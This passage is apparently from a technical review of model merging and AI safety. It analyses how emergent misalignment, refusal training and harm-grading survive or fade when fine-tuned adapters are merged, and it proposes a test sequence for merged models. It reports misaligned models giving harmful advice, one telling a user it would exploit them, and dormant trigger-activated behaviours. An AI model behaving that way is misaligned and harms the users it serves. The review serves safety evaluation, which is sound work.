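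People who merge adapters do not normally match their lengths, so Zhou and Rodolà also ran merges without that step. The mathematics adapter produced the same order at all five mixing weights they tried. The retrieval adapter removed both behaviours when it made up only 10% of the mixture. When its length was matched to the misaligned adapter's, the decline had been gradual, so its natural length probably explains the difference. A strong enough benign adapter can evidently remove the narrow harm as well, but whether a given adapter is strong enough cannot be judged from λ alone.

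Zhou and Rodolà attribute this order to redundancy, arguing that the adapter encodes the narrow behaviour in more than one way and the broad one less robustly. A difference in strength would produce the same order. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer whenever an internal signal exceeds 1, and fine-tuning has raised that signal to 3 on medical questions and 1.5 on general ones. If a merge halves both, the medical signal falls to 1.5 and the general one to 0.75. The model still gives harmful medical advice but no longer gives harmful answers to general questions.

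Some dispositions fade more gradually. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on conversations that expressed high or low levels of five standard personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They then added the task vector for each level of each trait to the base model, with scaling coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0. The model's score on a personality questionnaire correlated with the coefficient at above 0.9. Unlike emergent misalignment, these traits were training targets. The questionnaire also averages many answers on a five-point scale, so its score can reflect small changes in a tendency even while a count of answers below a cut-off stays at zero.

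Sun and colleagues had less control over trait scores when they added five personality vectors at once. The average correlation between coefficient and score fell to about 0.58, or 0.65 with DARE. The vectors overlapped, with cosines above 0.3, apparently because they all also contained a common conversational style. Subtracting the vector for low openness lowered the openness score from 4.24 to 3.44, when it should have raised it. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting low-trait vectors raised the scores, but their table gives values below the base model's for all five traits. They also observe that the altered models tended to reply that an AI has no feelings. Removing the common conversational style would explain both the lower scores and these replies.

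The vectors also worked in models that had been trained differently. Adding a vector learned from English conversations, at 1.4 times its normal strength, raised a Korean-language model's extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44. This is convenient for developers, but it also means a merge intended only to change a model's manner can bring along unwanted behaviour. With the vector at double strength, the low-agreeableness model told the user it would exploit them and then throw them away.

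### Harsh rules and random pruning

The merge rule affects how quickly a misaligned parent's behaviour fades. The table shows what remained of the broad and narrow behaviours in merges with a benign partner at λ = 0.2. These runs used fewer answers than the earlier ones, so the figures for weighted averaging differ slightly.

| Merge rule | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
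|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 55% | 70% | 44% | 69% |
| DARE | 56% | 76% | 43% | 69% |
| Keep the largest changes, then average | 40% | 70% | 37% | 61% |
| TIES | 26% | 50% | 14% | 36% |
| DARE with TIES | 39% | 59% | 33% | 49% |

TIES damaged the behaviours more than averaging did at every mixing weight λ up to 0.4, and by λ = 0.5 almost nothing of them remained under any merging rule. Zhou and Rodolà point out that TIES damaged both behaviours, so its effect is not specific to misalignment.

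Some of the damage from TIES may come from scale. TIES takes the mean of the changes that agree in sign, while a weighted average adds up the weighted changes. If both adapters change a weight by 0.5 and λ is 0.2, the weighted changes are 0.4 and 0.1. Their sum is 0.5, but if TIES is applied to these weighted changes, the result is their mean, 0.25. Comparing the rules with a scaling coefficient tuned separately for each would show how much of the damage remains.

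Zhou and Rodolà also pruned the misaligned adapters without merging them. They kept either the largest weight changes or an equal number chosen at random.

| Changes kept | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 50% | 88% | 94% | 87% | 99% |
| Largest 25% | 74% | 86% | 57% | 80% |
| Random 75% | 48% | 67% | 36% | 59% |
| Random 50% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 6% |
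| Random 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Keeping a random quarter of the adapter's changes in the pruning test was useless. DARE also drops changes at random, but it enlarges the ones it keeps to compensate, and it did about as well as plain averaging. The description of the pruning test doesn't include this rescaling, so random pruning apparently weakened the adapter's overall effect as well as removing individual changes.

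The figures fit that explanation. Keeping a random half of the changes should have roughly the same effect as halving all of them. It left 1% of the broad misalignment, as did an equal merge with a benign partner. Keeping a random three quarters left 48% in Qwen, compared with 51% for a benign merge at λ = 0.25. In Llama, the two figures were 36% and 30%.

Keeping the largest changes, by contrast, preserves most of the adapter's strength. If four changes are 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the largest alone has 82% of the squared length, while one chosen at random has 25% on average. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the direction of an adapter's changes matters, not their size. Their test does rule out that misalignment depends on many tiny changes. But random pruning also altered the adapter's overall strength, so it cannot separate direction from size. The same objection applies to their main evidence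 for redundancy, a series of random subsets in which the narrow behaviour outlasted the broad one in all 30 comparisons. Rescaling the surviving changes, as DARE does, would improve the test.

### An ability that neither parent has

A by-product of training can also be useful. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe language models that answer questions about the activations of another model. Their program takes an activation vector v from the model under study and adds it to the oracle's own activations h at a placeholder in the question:

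new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The formula gives the added vector the same length as h, so that it is neither negligible nor dominant. The oracle then answers in ordinary language. It was trained to answer questions about a model's instructions, do yes-or-no classification, and guess the text near the activation.

One of the tests is a version of the game Taboo, in which the model under study has learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle has to name the word, which it was not trained to do. Karvonen and colleagues found that a more varied training mixture generally helped on such tests, and the full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

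Zhou and Rodolà tested whether merging could replace the mixed training. Using Qwen3-8B, they merged an oracle trained only on classification with one trained only on questions about instructions, and compared the results with an oracle trained on both. For the secret-word test, Taboo, they excluded prompts from which the base model could already work out the word. The jointly trained oracle found the word in 23.7% of the remaining cases, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. The merges, which included weighted sums and TIES, scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge kept 84% of the jointly trained oracle's gain in classification but reached only 53% of its Taboo score.

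Their explanation is geometric. A weighted sum of two task vectors lies in the plane containing both. If the parents' vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third number in the sum is zero whatever the coefficients. If joint training produces (1, 1, 2), the closest merge is (1, 1, 0), which has a third of the joint vector's squared length, since (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 1/3.

For the real oracles, the closest weighted sum of the parents' vectors captured 37% of the joint vector's squared length on Qwen3 and 30% on Google's Gemma 2. Using separate coefficients for each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. The parents' vectors were almost perpendicular, so a more sophisticated rule would have had little overlap to resolve.

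Zhou and Rodolà then divided the joint vector into the part inside the plane and the remainder. The part inside the plane scored 9.7%, and the remainder alone scored zero. Gradually adding the remainder back raised the score almost linearly to 23.7%. The end point had to be 23.7%, because the two parts together are by definition the jointly trained oracle. The 9.7% score is more informative, since it shows that the best geometric approximation of the joint oracle inside the plane lacks most of its ability.

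The size of the remainder is weaker evidence than it seems, because two training runs on identical data also end with somewhat different weights, and many of the differences don't affect what the model can do. A second jointly trained oracle might lie far outside the plane of these parents for that reason alone. Comparing two joint runs would show how much of the remainder is accidental. The argument also applies only to weighted sums. TIES can leave the plane because it treats every weight separately, so the evidence against it is its failure in Zhou and Rodolà's test.

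The best merge beat the better parent by about three points, so their summary that merging cannot create such an ability is slightly too strong. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) reports that merged language models usually perform between their parents, but that their internal representations of grammar can be better than those of either parent. A merge can exceed its parents at something that was never a training target, although in the Taboo test it gained much less than joint training did.

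*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public Qwen3 oracles often give vague answers, invent details when pressed, and sometimes succeed just by paraphrasing text near the activation. In Taboo, that text may include hints about the word. Excluding prompts that the base model could solve reduces this problem, but some of the 23.7% may still be skilful guesses from hints.

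### Joint training and merging of bad adapters

Nadaf made a similar comparison for emergent misalignment, using a merge as a control. He trained four adapters, one each on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and added their changes with a scaling coefficient of 1. He also trained a single adapter on the same total amount of bad data from all four fields, and another on a mixture of harmless data. He then measured, in nats, how much the log probability of prepared answers changed relative to the untouched model. A rise of one nat multiplies an answer's probability by about 2.7.

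| Model | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bad adapters, merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| One adapter, trained on all the bad data | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| One adapter, trained on harmless data | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Joint training scored 12.6 nats higher than merging in the first column, which Nadaf had chosen beforehand as the main measure. He attributes this to an interaction between the fields during training. But by the same measure, the merge of four misaligned adapters looks hardly any worse than a model trained on harmless data, apparently because fine-tuning made all the prepared answers more probable, including the good ones. The last column corrects for this by subtracting the rise for aligned answers, and by that measure the merged model is the most misaligned of the three.

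So the experiment does not settle whether joint training makes misalignment worse than merging does. Its results agree with the finding that misaligned parents pass on the trait they share, but only in the last column. They also show that tracking only the probability of bad answers is risky. The difference between the two jointly trained adapters was clear when Nadaf compared them in human-like free conversation scored by a judge, with 26.9% of answers misaligned after bad data and 1.0% after harmless data.

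### What a clean test leaves open

Zhou and Rodolà's results show why general questions are not enough to test a model made by merging a possibly misaligned adapter with harmless ones. Suppose the adapter gives misaligned answers to 20% of general questions and 50% of medical ones, and merging at λ = 0.4 reduces these rates to 10% and 37% of their original values, as it did for the medical version of Qwen. The merged model then gives misaligned answers to 2% of general questions and 18.5% of medical ones. A tester who collects 50 independent answers to general questions has a 36% chance of seeing no misaligned ones. With 50 answers to medical questions, the tester would almost certainly see at least one.

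The remedy is to test in each parent's own field. Zhou and Rodolà set general questions in a hospital or a bank, and a tester can easily do the same for law, programming or any other field a parent was trained on. Their medical questions measure bad conduct in a medical setting more than the accuracy of medical advice, so a tester should add ordinary requests for advice and have someone competent check the answers. If a parent's developer has not disclosed its training data, the tester has to try a range of fields.

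It also helps to test every parent before merging. Broad misalignment is strongest in the parents, and averaging will not remove it if several of them share it. The measured rate depends on the choice of questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, so their results might not hold for a merge that also averages the word tables, normalising steps and output layers of fully fine-tuned models. A language model assigned nearly all their misalignment scores. A second language model, from another developer, agreed with it well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and so did one person who rated 62 answers (0.80). However, two language models can share a bias, and one person's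 ratings are only a small check.

Emergent misalignment may be less stable than these merges suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but that this apparent effect was largely due to a difference in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A merged model that passes its tests should therefore be retested after any further fine-tuning, even if the new data looks harmless.

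## Testing refusal and other safety training after a merge

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and some also train models to judge how harmful a request is. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged one model of each kind. The merged models still refused, but they could barely judge how harmful a request was.

### Refusal kept, grading lost

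Both parents came from Gemma-3-1B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model with about a billion weights. One parent, the grader, was trained to rate medical prompts from 0 (harmless) to 3 (most harmful). The other, the refuser, was trained to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. Choudhary and colleagues merged the two using four rules, all with λ = 0.5. The table gives percentages.

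| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Spherical interpolation | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The plain average kept (81.1 − 28.7) / (88.0 − 28.7) = 0.88 of the gain in refusal and (12.7 − 0.3) / (77.0 − 0.3) = 0.16 of the gain in grading. The two versions of TIES kept at least 0.90 of the gain in refusal and less than 0.01 of the gain in grading. Spherical interpolation adds no real evidence because the parents' complete weights point in almost the same direction, so the merging software falls back on linear interpolation.

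Choudhary and colleagues conclude that recognition of harm collapsed into broad refusal. However, the merged models may have kept some ability to recognise harm but stopped replying with a grade. Random guessing among four equally common grades would be right 25% of the time, so scores of 0.3% and 0.8% suggest that the models usually gave no grade. Restricting their replies to the four grades would help to distinguish between these explanations.

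The plain average still distinguished jailbreaks from harmless prompts. It refused 81.1% of the jailbreaks and 19.0% of the harmless prompts, a gap of 62.1 points, compared with 61.8 points for the refuser. The grader refused only 0.8% of the jailbreaks, but it may have answered many of the others with a number instead of helping.

### How far size explains the result

The parents' task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so the two rounds of training did not push the weights in opposite directions. But the refuser's task vector was four to five times as long as the grader's in every layer. Choudhary and colleagues blame this difference in length, which they link to the amount of training. The refuser was trained on nearly 262,000 examples and the grader on 9,000.

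This plausibly explains the TIES results, because TIES favours large changes, and the refuser won 73.5% of the sign conflicts. It is less obvious why size matters so much in a plain average, which halves both parents' changes regardless of their size.

To test the explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refuser on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges.

| Model | Grading, full data | Grading, equal data | Refusal, full data | Refusal, equal data |
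|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser alone | 0.8 | 0.4 | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 10.5 | 81.1 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0.4 | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 20.0 | 85.3 | 29.2 |

Grading recovered only under DARE with TIES, but that merge lost almost all of the refuser's gain over the base. Under the plain average, retention of refusal fell from 0.88 to 0.62, but retention of grading also fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.13. Choudhary and colleagues take the rerun as causal support for their explanation, while noting that the retrained refuser was also weaker on its own. The support is partial at best. As evidence that the refuser's vector had shrunk, they report that the share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, but they don't report the vector's new length. DARE also drops changes at random, so the reversal under DARE with TIES needs repeating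 with other random seeds.

A simpler explanation for the plain average's result in both runs is that half of the grader's change may be too little to make the model reply with grades. Averaging the grader with the untouched base would test this. If that merge also scored about 12%, the refuser would have contributed little to the loss.

Choudhary and colleagues propose two further experiments: rescaling the vectors to equal length and trying other mixing weights. If the refuser's vector is 4.5 times as long, giving the refuser a share of 0.18 would make the two contributions about equal and keep 82% of the grader's change. Whether the merged model would still refuse is unknown.

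They also looked for the smallest set of attention heads that each model needed for its task. Every merged model still relied on 49–65% of the heads that the grader had needed, yet none could grade. Checking that a merged model still uses the same parts of the network is therefore no substitute for testing what it does. These results all come from one small model and one pair of parents, and larger models may keep both abilities better.

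### Unsafe parents and safe ones

The best-known warning about merging and safety is a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. Choudhary and colleagues cite it for the finding that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the stronger claim that a merge can be highly misaligned even when every parent is safe. But the conclusion it then describes, that a single misaligned expert can dominate the merged model, is about an unsafe parent, so the claim about safe parents needs separate evidence.

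*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), a paper mainly about weaknesses that merged models inherit from a shared base, includes a reassuring control. The researchers took five models fine-tuned for different tasks from the same aligned base, merged every pair, and gave the ten merged models openly harmful requests. They almost never complied. This fits the division into common and private parts, because all the parents had inherited their refusals from that base. The requests were not disguised, however, so the control provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

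Refusal fared much worse when only one parent had safety training. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained five adapters on Qwen3.5 models, one each for mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual work and safety, and merged all five. They also varied the length of training, up to five times the usual stopping point, which is where the loss on held-out examples is lowest. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the merged 4-billion-weight model refused.

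| Merge rule | Usual stopping point | Three times as long | Five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25.5 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| TIES | 53.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| DARE with TIES | 53.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 |

The scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the test used 200 requests and has a standard error of about 3 points. TIES's lead over averaging is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 68.5 and 64.0 could be.

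Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a localised change to the weights, which TIES preserves. The size of the change after merging may matter as much. A plain average of five parents shrinks a change found in only one of them to a fifth of its size, while TIES can keep it at full size. Like refusal, mathematics declined under averaging, with the same merged model's score falling from 64.8% with the shortest training to 20.3% with the longest.

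We can't calculate retention from these results, because Kozodoi and colleagues don't report how often the safety parent or the original model refused. They also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of the apparent advantage of TIES could come from indiscriminate refusal.

Their fifth merge rule, the greedy soup, never exceeded 23.0%. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that choosing parents by accuracy may exclude the safety parent. An evolutionary search that scores only skills could fail the same way.

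### Mixing an aligned model back towards its base

Sometimes one of the parents is a base model with no safety training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed instruction-tuned models with the base models they were tuned from, because instruction tuning makes models overconfident. On a general knowledge test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the base version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned version. An equal mixture (λ = 0.5) reduced the gap to 0.27 and raised accuracy from 39.8% to 44.1%. They describe λ = 0.5 as a simple default that works well across benchmarks.

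They also ran two safety tests. ToxiGen concerns toxic statements, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so a higher score means more of it. Here λ is the instruction-tuned model's share of the merge.

| λ | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen2.5, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
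| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Most of the loss came in the first step away from the instruction-tuned model. At λ = 0.9, Gemma kept only 35% of its gain on ToxiGen but 98% of its gain on an instruction-following test. At the recommended λ = 0.5, the ToxiGen gain had disappeared. Hazardous knowledge barely changed because the base model already had it and instruction tuning had removed little or none of it.

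The meaning of the ToxiGen scores is less clear. Hu and colleagues describe the test as measuring generated toxicity, but Gemma scored exactly 43.2 as a base model and at λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Freely written text is unlikely to produce such a constant score, whereas a yes-or-no test would produce one if the model gave nearly the same answer every time. If the test was run that way, some of the fall reflects a lost ability to judge toxic statements, much like the lost grading ability in Choudhary and colleagues' merges. Neither test measures refusal.

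Hu and colleagues argue that a merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public and no merged model was less safe than its base. Their scores don't quite support the second claim. All nine Qwen mixtures scored between 1.0 and 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, and most mixtures of both models scored slightly higher than their bases on hazardous knowledge, though these differences are small and may be noise. More importantly, the mixtures follow instructions much better than the base, which makes them more useful to someone seeking harmful help. A company that replaces its instruction-tuned model with a mixture also gives its users a less safe model than before, regardless of which other models are public.

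### Repairing the safety training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the developer doesn't intend it, so a parent may have lost some of its safety training before the merge. *Language Models Are Homer Simpson!*, a paper from 2024, restores it by adding a safety vector:

repaired = damaged + s × (aligned − unsafe),

where the unsafe model is typically a copy of the aligned one after fine-tuning on harmful answers. This is the same arithmetic that Ilharco and colleagues used to make GPT-2 less toxic. The paper reports little or no loss of performance. A value of s that is too high can make the model refuse harmless requests, though, and *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that the merging methods then available did not resolve this conflict.

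A developer who still has the aligned model they started fine-tuning from can also average its weights with those of the fine-tuned model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that this reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task, without extra safety data. The procedure resembles Hu and colleagues' mixing, but it moves the weights towards a model with safety training instead of one without it.

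Both methods change the whole model, whereas *SafeMERGE* (2025) changes only selected layers. According to Roy and colleagues, it measures the cosine between the task changes and a safety model's changes in each layer. A layer keeps its task changes if the cosine is above a threshold and otherwise gets the safety model's changes. In tests on models fine-tuned for mathematics and medical questions, SafeMERGE altered between 28 and 34 adapter layers and balanced safety and skill better than adding a safety vector throughout the model. The threshold could matter a lot, because task vectors are often nearly perpendicular and many layers may have cosines close to zero. Song and Zheng describe a finer-grained alternative, LED-Merging, which uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most for safety or for a task and keeps conflicting updates apart.

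Safety data can also guide the choice of mixing weights or scaling coefficients. Hammoud and colleagues generated synthetic safety examples and included them in the data used to optimise a merge, treating alignment as one more skill to preserve. The method suits an evolutionary search, provided the final safety test uses different prompts. It works only if at least one parent, or the base, already has the safe behaviour.

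Roy and colleagues build the protection into the merge rule. Their method, AlignMerge, starts from an instruction-tuned model and looks for the change in weights that minimises the sum of three costs:

- the distance from the parents,
- movement in the directions to which answers on safety prompts are most sensitive,
- any shortfall below a minimum alignment score.

Suppose the parents' average change is (0.6, 0.8) and only the first direction affects safety. Let x be the merge's movement in that direction. If the first penalty is the squared distance from the average and the second is 4x², the method minimises (x − 0.6)² + 4x², which gives x = 0.12. The merge therefore makes only a fifth of the average change in the direction that affects safety and the full change in the other. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

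| Model | Toxic outputs | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned starting model | 18.4% | 73.5 |
| Safety parent | 6.1% | 69.2 |
| First task parent | 25.8% | 79.1 |
| Second task parent | 24.1% | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 78.4 |
| TIES | 17.6% | 78.2 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8% | 77.4 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 79.6 |

The plain average was more toxic than the starting model, even though one of its parents was the safety model. Its other parents, the task models, were even more toxic than the merge. AlignMerge kept 82% of the safety parent's improvement over the starting model, compared with 54% for SafeMERGE. Roy and colleagues say AlignMerge matches or exceeds the best expert's skills, but it scored about a point below the better task parent in reasoning, helpfulness and following instructions.

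The two safety penalties do not easily explain the whole result. They apply when the merged model moves away from the starting model or falls below its alignment score, yet the merged model was much less toxic than the starting model. Removing either penalty raised toxic outputs to 14–15%, still an improvement on 18.4%. The rest of the improvement may come from the mixing weights, since AlignMerge gives better-aligned parent models more weight. A plain weighted average with the same weights would show how much they contribute.

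Training on preference data is another remedy if the developer is willing to train the merged model. *CoMerge* (2026) treats each specialist's answer as the preferred one and the answer from a task-arithmetic merge as the rejected one. The safety portion uses 1,000 prompts. *CoMerge* acknowledges that the specialist's answer will sometimes be poor and the merged model's acceptable, in which case training pushes the model toward the worse answer.

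A model can have hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a particular input triggers them. Merging weakens some of these, while others appear only after the merge, according to research cited in *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Subtracting the suspected weight changes tends to damage ordinary skills, so Zhu, Hu and colleagues train a separate corrective vector and add it to the merged model (*From Parameters to Feature Space*, 2026).

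### A test sequence for the merged model

A merge of safe parent models may not be safe, so the merged model needs its own tests. Testers should use the exact file that users will run, with its final number format and prompt template. They should also run the same tests on the base model and every parent, because they can't compute retention without those results.

Reading a few dozen ordinary answers before measuring anything makes sense, because an automatic judge might count a garbled reply to a harmful request as safe. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that some merges of sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights produced degenerate text even though overall performance seemed to improve.

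The tester should next try openly harmful requests, then disguised ones, and record both whether each reply refuses and whether it gives harmful help, because a reply can do neither, as the grader's reply probably did. The test also needs enough prompts for a clean result to be informative. If a model fails on none of n independent prompts, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 200 prompts without a failure rule out only rates above about 1.5%.

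The same session should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, a merge that refused 85% of jailbreaks also refused 27% of harmless prompts, while one that refused 81% of jailbreaks refused 19% of harmless prompts. Setting limits for both rates in advance prevents the tester from choosing whichever number looks good.

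If a parent model learned a finer safety skill, such as grading harm or recognising toxic statements, that skill needs a separate test. The tester should score it once with free replies and once with replies restricted to the permitted answers. A large difference between the two scores means the merge damaged the model's ability to follow the reply format more than its judgement.

Testers should then repeat the harmful and harmless requests in each parent model's field, where signs of emergent misalignment can also last longer than they do in general conversation. The requests should include both easy and difficult tasks, since Song and Zheng warn that a merged model's safety may vary with how much capability a task requires.

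If the model fails, the easiest remedy is to try other mixing weights, in small steps near the safest parent. Hu and colleagues' first step of 0.1 was too large to show where Gemma's ToxiGen score began to fall. If no mixing weight works, the tester can try one of the repairs. After either change, the tester has to run the whole sequence again with new prompts, including the tests of ordinary skills, because a repair can restore refusals but weaken the abilities that were the reason for the merge.

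## What repeated merging does to a population of models

People often merge models that are themselves merges. Averaging leaves the architecture and the number of weights unchanged, so a merged model can be a parent in the next merge. Some lineages on Hugging Face contain a dozen merges in a row. Jenkin's objection to blending inheritance applies to these lineages.

### How averaging uses up variation

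Jenkin's argument concerned a single rare advantage. The equivalent here is a useful change found in only one model, which ten equal merges with models that lack it would reduce to 1/1024 of its strength. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Fisher applied the argument to the variation of a whole population. Selection can act only on differences between individuals, and blending removes those differences.

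Take the weight at one position, and suppose that its values across a large population have variance V (the average squared distance from the mean). Two unrelated parents with values x and y produce

z = (1 − λ)x + λy.

Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the constant's square, and the variances of unrelated quantities add. The merged models therefore have variance

(1 − λ)²V + λ²V = (λ² + (1 − λ)²)V.

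With λ = 0.5, the variance among the merged models is V/2. Each further round of random merging among these models halves it again, so it is V/1024 after ten rounds in total. By then each model is the average of 1,024 original ones, so the models are all similar.

Choosing one parent's value at random does not reduce the variance. Suppose half the models have a change of +1 at some position and half have −1, so V = 1. If random pairs average their values, a quarter of the offspring have +1, half have 0 and a quarter have −1, so the variance falls to 0.5. If each offspring instead takes one parent's value intact, half still have +1 and half −1, and the variance stays at 1.

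Adding task vectors can also preserve the variance. If x and y are now changes from the base model, s(x + y) has variance 2s²V, which equals V when s = 1/√2. In the example, a quarter of the offspring have +1.41, half have 0 and a quarter have −1.41. The variance is the same, but no offspring has either of the original values, and a private change still shrinks to 1/32 of its strength after ten rounds. The part that all the parents share grows by a factor of 1.41 each round.

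| Merge rule | Variance after one round | Variance after ten rounds | Common part after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, λ = 0.5 | 0.5V | V/1024 | Unchanged |
| Average, λ = 0.1 | 0.82V | 0.14V | Unchanged |
| Random choice of one parent's value | V | V | Unchanged |
| Sum of task vectors, s = 0.71 | V | V | 32 times as large |

A common part 32 times too large would almost certainly ruin the models. The remedy is to measure each parent's change from the population's average instead of from the base, add the two changes, multiply their sum by s = 0.71, and add the result to that average. This keeps both the common part and the variance.

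The table assumes a large population, unrelated parents chosen at random, no selection and no further training. If the parents' values have a correlation of ρ, averaging leaves a variance of (1 + ρ)V/2, so merging close relatives removes little variation because they differ little. In a small population, random choice also loses variation, since some values are not passed on by chance. The expected loss is 1/N of the variance per round for N models, so 20 models would have about 60% of their variance left after ten rounds. Real rules that pick values, such as TIES, choose partly by size and could raise or lower V.

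Fresh fine-tuning puts variation back. If it adds variance M in each round, averaging gives

next V = V/2 + M,

which settles at V = 2M. Half of the variation in every generation must then be new. Fisher considered this a serious difficulty for blending inheritance, because organisms would need far more mutation than biologists observe. It is less of a difficulty for models, since developers keep uploading newly fine-tuned ones, and their changes come from training data instead of from chance.

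Population parameter averaging, a training method introduced by Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues in 2023, depends on this balance. It trains several networks at once, varying the order and treatment of the data, and regularly moves each network's weights slightly towards the population average. If each network moves 1% of the way, the differences between them shrink to 99% of their size and the variance to about 98%. Training adds variation between these steps, and the variance settles at about 50 times the amount added each time. The networks stay different enough to learn different things but close enough for their average to work. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues reported that these networks were, on average, more accurate than networks trained separately.

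### Merging close relatives

Nobody controls that balance in a public repository. In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied merges there by measuring the similarity between the parents' task vectors, which they call model kinship. They traced the ancestry of YamshadowExperiment28-7B, a descendant of Mistral-7B and one of the highest-scoring merged models on a public leaderboard, along two lines of 14 and 12 merges. The table shows part of the shorter line. The gain is the merged model's average score minus the mean of its parents' scores, and kinship here is the correlation between the parents' task vectors.

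| Merge | Average score | Gain | Kinship | Distance between parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 72.25 | 2.89 | 0.02 | 20.41 |
| 2nd | 72.74 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 6.16 |
| 4th | 74.12 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 4.81 |
| 8th | 75.04 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 2.90 |
| 12th | 76.86 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.61 |

The squared distance between the parents fell by a factor of about 160 over eleven further merges, whereas halving it each time would have reduced it by a factor of 2,048. The algebra predicts this slower fall when the parents are already related and fine-tuned models occasionally join the line. These pairs are not a random sample of the population, though, because Hu and colleagues worked backwards from a model that had already succeeded.

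The stalled gains have been compared to inbreeding, and the late merges in these lines did produce models nearly the same as their parents. But the comparison is misleading about harm, because those merges did no real harm. Inbred animals suffer because they often receive the same harmful variant from both parents, and such a variant stays hidden when it comes from only one. A merged model has a single number at each position, so it has no hidden variants to expose.

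This also explains most of the statistical link between kinship and gain. Across a sample of public merges, the cosine between the parents' task vectors had a correlation of −0.45 with the gain and −0.66 with its absolute value. Merging two nearly identical parents produces a near copy of them, so the merge can't gain or lose much. Low kinship allows a large change but doesn't determine whether it is an improvement. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the paper lists 37 merges but its reported p-values are consistent with a sample of about 15.

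Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. A greedy search merged every pair, kept the three best models from the whole pool, and repeated this until the best three stopped changing. Their remedy adds one merge to each generation, between the best model and the candidate least related to it. They tested the models on resistance to common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), common sense (Winogrande) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

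| Model | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 68.26 | 77.19 | 40.03 | 61.82 |
| MetaMath | 44.89 | 75.77 | 70.51 | 63.72 |
| OpenChat | 52.15 | 80.74 | 65.96 | 66.28 |
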